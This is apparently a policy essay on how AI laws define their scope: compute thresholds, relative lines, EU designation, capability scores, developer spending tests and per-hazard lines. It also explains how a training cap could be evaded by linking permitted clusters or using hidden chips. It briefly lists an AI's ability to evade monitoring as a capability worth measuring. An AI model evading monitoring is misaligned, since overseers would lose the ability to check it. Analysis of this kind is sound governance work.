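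Monitoring human researchers is becoming less useful as AI takes over some of their work. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cautions that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating research, and that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. Even so, a custodian that wanted to restrict research would now have to monitor the use of existing models as well as the work of people.

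Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse central control over chips, training runs and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon. Readers who doubt this will see the government's powers as the more immediate danger.

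### Permission after an assessment

The custodian could allow runs above the line if the developer showed that they were safe. The ban would then block far fewer harmless runs. Belfield describes a gradual path in which developers would first notify the government, then submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as with rocket launches and some biological experiments.

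It wouldn't reduce the number of developers who need permission. That number would grow as the line fell, and the custodian would have more discretion over each developer. Lifland and colleagues favour a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging the risk. They concede that such judgements are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than a simple numerical rule would be.

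The custodian would also have to predict from a plan what a model could do, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all, and testing a finished model would come too late. Researchers have no reliable way to make that prediction. A cautious custodian might refuse nearly everything above the line, which would leave the ban as broad as before.

### When the line can no longer be enforced

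Each of these replies assumes that the custodian can enforce its line. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that the custodian will lose this ability if dangerous training becomes possible on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett supports the plan and helped write the MIRI draft, but sees this as a way it could fail.

The problem could arise quickly, judging by the draft's own numbers. Clark calculates that the largest unmonitored cluster, with 16 H100 chips, performs about 4.6 × 10^19 operations an hour and would need two and a half years to reach the 10^24 cap. The table shows how long the same cluster would take three years from now to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today.

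| Yearly gain (a) | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 33 days |
| 10 | 10^21 | 22 hours |

To keep the same assurance, the custodian would have to shrink the largest permitted cluster by a factor of *a* each year. A single H100 would need monitoring after about two and a half years at *a* = 3, or 14 months at *a* = 10. These times would be longer if efficiency gains are smaller at small scales, as some experiments suggest. Scher and colleagues recognise that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

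Developers could also combine permitted clusters. A hundred of them, linked over the internet with no loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in nine days. Real connections would make this slower. The draft forbids networking chips to get around the limit, but inspectors would have to find the network before they could enforce this. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and notes that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

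Once someone has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage. No government can currently prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. The custodian would have to monitor how people use computers as well as how they train models. Barnett thinks even this might be effectively impossible for a model that was already public.

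The drift could therefore end with the custodian losing control of training. It could also go through a period in which the rules cover almost everyone but stop only those who obey them. A small company would need permission for a routine training run, while a hostile government or a determined group trained what it liked on hidden chips. That outcome would have the drawbacks of total control and few of its benefits. Lowering a legal threshold is much easier than finding the computers it applies to, so this outcome seems more likely than a custodian that really controls all training.

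Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can erase knowledge of a method. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, while states' refusal to accept inspections would be reversible. Governments would have no clear sign that they were about to pass the point of no return, so Barnett wants them to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. Barnett considers the burden of these steps relatively small, but small buyers would give up owning their hardware before any government had decided that a ban was necessary.

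## Other ways to define the scope, and whether they stop the drift

A fixed compute line covers more harmless models as budgets grow and misses more dangerous ones as methods improve. Researchers and lawmakers have suggested several other ways to decide which models or companies a law covers. Three imagined models, all finished in December 2026, make them easier to compare:

- The large harmless model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a general-purpose model that scores close to the best on general tests. Its developer left material on pathogens and hacking out of the training data, and careful tests find no dangerous ability. The developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research.
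- The small dangerous model took 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It is a protein-design tool, trained mainly on biological sequences, that would be a real help to a biologist trying to make a virus more harmful. Its developer spends $20 million a year.
- The mid-sized general model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It is about as capable as the best models of two years ago and adds nothing to the dangers they already pose. Its developer is a start-up that spends $150 million a year.

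A law aimed only at dangerous models should cover the small model and neither of the others. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead covers the two harmless models and misses the small one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes the mid-sized model, but it still covers the large harmless one and misses the small dangerous one.

### A line relative to the largest run

Lawmakers could set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date, so that it rises whenever someone sets a record. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. In their example, a regulator resets the threshold every three months to a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. Any model trained in those three months with at least that much compute has extra reporting duties.

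Defining the scope relative to the largest training run largely stops the drift caused by growing budgets. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is about 15 new models a year that use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, and that number barely changes between 2025 and 2028. The median is six to eight models a year if the cutoff is about a third of the largest run, and 20 to 24 if it is about a thirtieth.

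The actual counts have varied more than these medians. From 2020 to 2023, the yearly count within a factor of ten was 7, 19, 16 and then 11. The forecasts also count only new models. If legal duties applied to a model for as long as people used it, the total number of covered models would still grow by about 15 a year. To prevent that, the regulator would have to lift the duties from old models as the threshold rose past them.

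The drawback is that the line is no longer tied to a fixed level of danger. It rises by a factor of g a year while hazard compute falls by a factor of a, so each year the ratio between them grows by a factor of g × a. Suppose both are at 5 × 10^25 FLOP today, with g = 5 and a = 3. In two years, the line would be at 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP and hazard compute at about 5.6 × 10^24. Someone could then train the dangerous model with less than a two-hundredth of the compute that would bring it under the law. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between fixed and relative lines depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

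The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A tenth of the largest known run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a tenth of the best guess for the largest actual run is 10^26 FLOP. One company's record-breaking run could also release its competitors from their duties, even though their models hadn't changed. A relative compute threshold doesn't reliably cover the most capable models either, since some of Anthropic's frontier models this year used less than 10^26 FLOP.

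### Compute as a filter, followed by tests

Another option is to keep the compute threshold but exempt a model if tests show that the law shouldn't cover it. Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, concludes that lawmakers should not use training compute alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen for developers that deserve closer attention. Heim and Koessler reached much the same view.

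Transformer describes one possible version of the second stage, in which the government would have every model above the line tested for dangerous abilities and restrict only those found to be dangerous. If no model at a given scale turned out to be dangerous, the government could raise the line.

Suppose 100 models are above the compute threshold and ten of them are dangerous. Suppose also that tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The law would then restrict eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones, and exempt two dangerous models and 81 harmless ones. Without the tests, it would restrict all 100. Even mediocre tests would therefore exempt most of the harmless models, but they would also exempt some dangerous ones that the threshold alone would have covered.

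As training budgets grow, more models would still cross a fixed filter each year, so the drift would lead to more testing instead of more restrictions. The filter also misses dangerous models below it. Transformer argues that testing every model would crush start-ups and waste effort on thousands of obviously harmless models, but it leaves open whether the filter should eventually be lowered as smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

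The EU already has a second stage, with a different test. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines (copy published by PPC Land, 2025), the provider has the burden of proof and submits its arguments when it notifies the Commission, which may be before training is complete. It may therefore have to rely on forecasts of the model's scores on standard tests. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider has to notify it again when the facts change substantially.

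The most natural argument for an exemption is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The mid-sized general model would have a good chance of being exempted on this basis, and more models should qualify as the frontier advances. This could offset much of the drift from growing budgets, though each model would need its own application. But the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the same compute that brought the model under the law also weighs against exempting it.

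The large harmless model has a much harder case because it does match the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports an argument for keeping it out of the top tier. It interprets the law as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk for a model to be in that tier. Under the guidelines, a provider can try to show that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but can't cite safety measures as a reason. The developer in the example left dangerous material out of the training data, which it would call a characteristic of the model. The Commission could call it a safety measure, and the guidelines don't settle which it is.

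### Triggers based on measured ability

A law could cover models based on what they can do instead of the compute used to train them. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a threshold normally match the purpose of the rule. For a rule meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability, this suggests testing models for that ability. They compare this with the American limit on lead in children's products, which regulators enforce by measuring lead.

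Timing is the main difficulty, because a developer can't test a model before it exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can't be expected to follow rules about its training data if it learns only after release that the rules apply.

A test of what a model can do may come after the model has been released. *The Epoch Brief*, from Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), summarises a controlled experiment in which a model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. A law with a hacking test would probably have covered GLM 5.3, but anyone could already download the model.

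Ability triggers can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under the law. Governments depend heavily on developers' own research into these dangers, so they could end up knowing less than before. Independent testers would help, but someone would still have to decide which models they test.

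#### A general capability score

A single score for general ability would be easier to administer than a test for each danger. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki recently suggested that companies slow frontier development by adopting common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, he would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

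These limits would control the pace of development rather than decide which companies a law covers, but a law could use a general capability score as its trigger. The score would cover an efficient frontier model that a compute line misses. However, a fixed score would cover more developers even faster than a fixed compute line, because better methods and bigger budgets both raise scores. With g = 5 and a = 3, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach a fixed score about ten months after them, compared with 17 months for a fixed compute line. A score that rose with the frontier would avoid this but would have the same problem as a relative compute line.

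A general score is also a poor measure of a particular danger. The large harmless model would score close to 174, while a protein-design tool can't be scored on tests written for language models. The scale can also change. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method for calculating Epoch AI's index that gives better estimates of its uncertainty. Researchers should make improvements like this, but a revision could suddenly move a model across a legal threshold. A law would have to name a fixed version of the index, and that version would become outdated as models reached the top of its tests.

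#### The EU's power to designate

The EU Act's ability trigger lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

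The Commission seems not to have used this power before enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the new enforcement powers but names no designated model, and says the 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting. The lack of a named model isn't proof, but a designation would be hard to keep quiet because the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

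The power could cover an efficient general-purpose model that uses little compute, so it partly corrects for better algorithms. But it probably couldn't cover the small dangerous model, which isn't general-purpose. ESM3, a real biological model, shows the problem. It works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and can design the rest of a protein when a user gives it a part.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier. They based these subjective judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. Other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

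The Act may not cover biological models, even if the warnings about their danger are right. Its criteria for designation mention biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had such models in mind. But the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign of generality, and they list models of physical systems as an example of what is out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, so that a model with many uses inside one field could qualify. They also suggest amending the Act to allow designation of dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. That would tie designation much more directly to danger, but it would require new legislation.

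### Tests based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Once a company is covered, the law can address everything the company does, regardless of how much compute it uses to train each model.

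A law that covers companies rather than individual models avoids most disputes about counting compute. Regulators don't have to decide whether a model's total includes synthetic data or failed runs, or whether an updated model counts as new. Better algorithms also don't help large companies escape the law, because it still applies if a covered company learns to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute.

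Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any single model. Thieves could steal a valuable training method from a company with poor security. Or a company might have a highly capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker one that does, and the two could be dangerous together. A rule applied to each model separately could miss both risks.

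A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot because so few companies would be involved, and that courts could treat the subsidiaries as one company, as they already do in banking and labour law.

A spending test would still drift, because more companies would reach $1 billion as the industry grew. If a company's research spending rose 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would go from $100 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Lawmakers could adjust the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this would be needed less often than with a limit based on models, because companies change more slowly than their products.

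Bommasani and colleagues are more doubtful about tests of this kind. They observe that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can develop influential and potentially risky models. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by some ordinary measures, like number of employees, and that a large company from another industry could exceed a size limit while only experimenting with AI.

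The last two objections are good arguments against counting employees or total revenue but weak ones against the $1 billion clause, which counts only spending on AI. Anthropic's proposal for large developers avoids them in a similar way. The DeepSeek objection is harder to answer, because a company with efficient methods can build a dangerous model without spending $1 billion, and this will become easier as hazard compute falls.

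Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law for large developers might not be enough if models far behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, though they think it would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for what such a law would miss. They suggest regulating the smaller companies separately, if there are few enough of them, or investing in making essential infrastructure more resistant to attack. Restricting who may use or possess powerful models is another option, but they think it would seriously limit personal liberty.

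A developer test can also treat identical models differently. If the start-up sold its mid-sized general model to a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI research, the law would then cover the model, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept this, since they aim to oversee the frontier companies. Their proposal is therefore clearer than a compute threshold about whom it is meant to cover, but it also covers the whole frontier from the start.

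### Separate lines for separate hazards

The revoked US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A law could extend this idea by setting a separate threshold for each hazard, with duties that address only that hazard. Bommasani and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that no single measure suits every kind of AI system, but they don't propose a set of thresholds.

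The main advantage of separate thresholds is that a government can lower one without lowering the others. If the compute needed for a dangerous protein-design tool fell threefold a year, a government could lower the biological threshold from 10^23 to 3.7 × 10^21 over three years without covering any more chatbots. But the lower threshold would also cover many more harmless biological models, including ones for crops and medicines.

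Separate thresholds for each danger help less with general-purpose models. Suppose that hacking requires 10^25 FLOP of training compute and help with biological weapons requires 10^26. Any general-purpose model above 10^25 would be covered by at least one rule, so the lowest threshold determines how many models the law covers. Separate thresholds would still reduce the burden, because the developer of a model between the two would have to test it for hacking but not for biology. But setting them would require good estimates of how much compute each danger requires, which nobody has.

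ESM3 also shows that a compute threshold for a single hazard can cover the wrong version of a model. Its developer made versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, while the two larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute to the smallest version. But by the usual formula, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the higher figure very likely belongs to the largest version.

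If so, a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models would cover the version behind a filter but miss the one anyone can download. The larger versions should do better on hard tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues say all three have the same core functions. A count of training operations doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model, which can matter as much as its size.

Rules outside AI law could address some of this. Qureshi and colleagues suggest adding biological models to the EU's export control list for items with both civilian and military uses. The list doesn't currently cover these models' weights (trained parameters) or software. They also suggest that the EU's planned biotechnology law require risk assessments for such tools. Export controls wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU, but neither approach would need to cover general-purpose models.

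### The three models under each design

The table is based on the assumptions that a relative threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, that the cutoff for a general capability score is set near the frontier, and that tests for dangerous abilities are accurate.

| Design | Large harmless model | Small dangerous model | Mid-sized general model | Change over time |
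|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10^25 | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covers more models; misses more dangerous ones |
| Fixed line at 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Not covered | The same, but later |
| Relative line | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Steady number of new models; misses more dangerous ones |
| Filter at 10^25, then hazard tests | Tested and released | Missed | Tested and released | More tests each year; misses more dangerous models |
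| EU line with rebuttal and designation | Probably covered | Probably missed | Probably released | Follows the frontier, case by case |
| General capability score | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Steady if the score rises with the frontier |
| Hazard tests for every model | Tested and released | Covered, but only after training | Tested and released | Covers more models only as more become dangerous |
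| $1 billion in AI research | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Covers more companies as spending grows |
| 10^23 for biology, 10^26 for the rest | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Each line drifts separately |

Only hazard tests for every model give the right result in all three cases, but they are the most expensive option. Combining compute thresholds with hazard tests could do nearly as well. A law could set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models and 10^25 for general-purpose ones, then test every model above its threshold for dangerous abilities. After testing, it would exempt both harmless models, as well as a harmless crop model, and keep covering the small dangerous one.

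The combination works because the small model in the example is a specialised biological tool. If the model were instead a chatbot, trained with the same 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a larger model, and could give equally useful help with a virus, the biological line would not apply. The general filter is 20 times higher than the chatbot's training compute, and its developer would be far too small to meet a spending test. Its general score would probably be unremarkable. The Commission could designate the chatbot because it is general-purpose, but only after someone had noticed the danger and shown that its capabilities or impact matched the top tier's.

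To catch the chatbot routinely, the government would have to lower the general filter to 5 × 10^23 and test every model above it. Epoch AI already knew of more than 300 models above 10^23 in 2025, so the government would be testing a large and growing number of models, nearly all of them harmless. The drift would continue, but most developers would face a test instead of the full set of duties. How much this helps depends on the cost of the tests and how far regulators can trust them. It would not help under a ban on training, because developers would need permission before there was a model to test.
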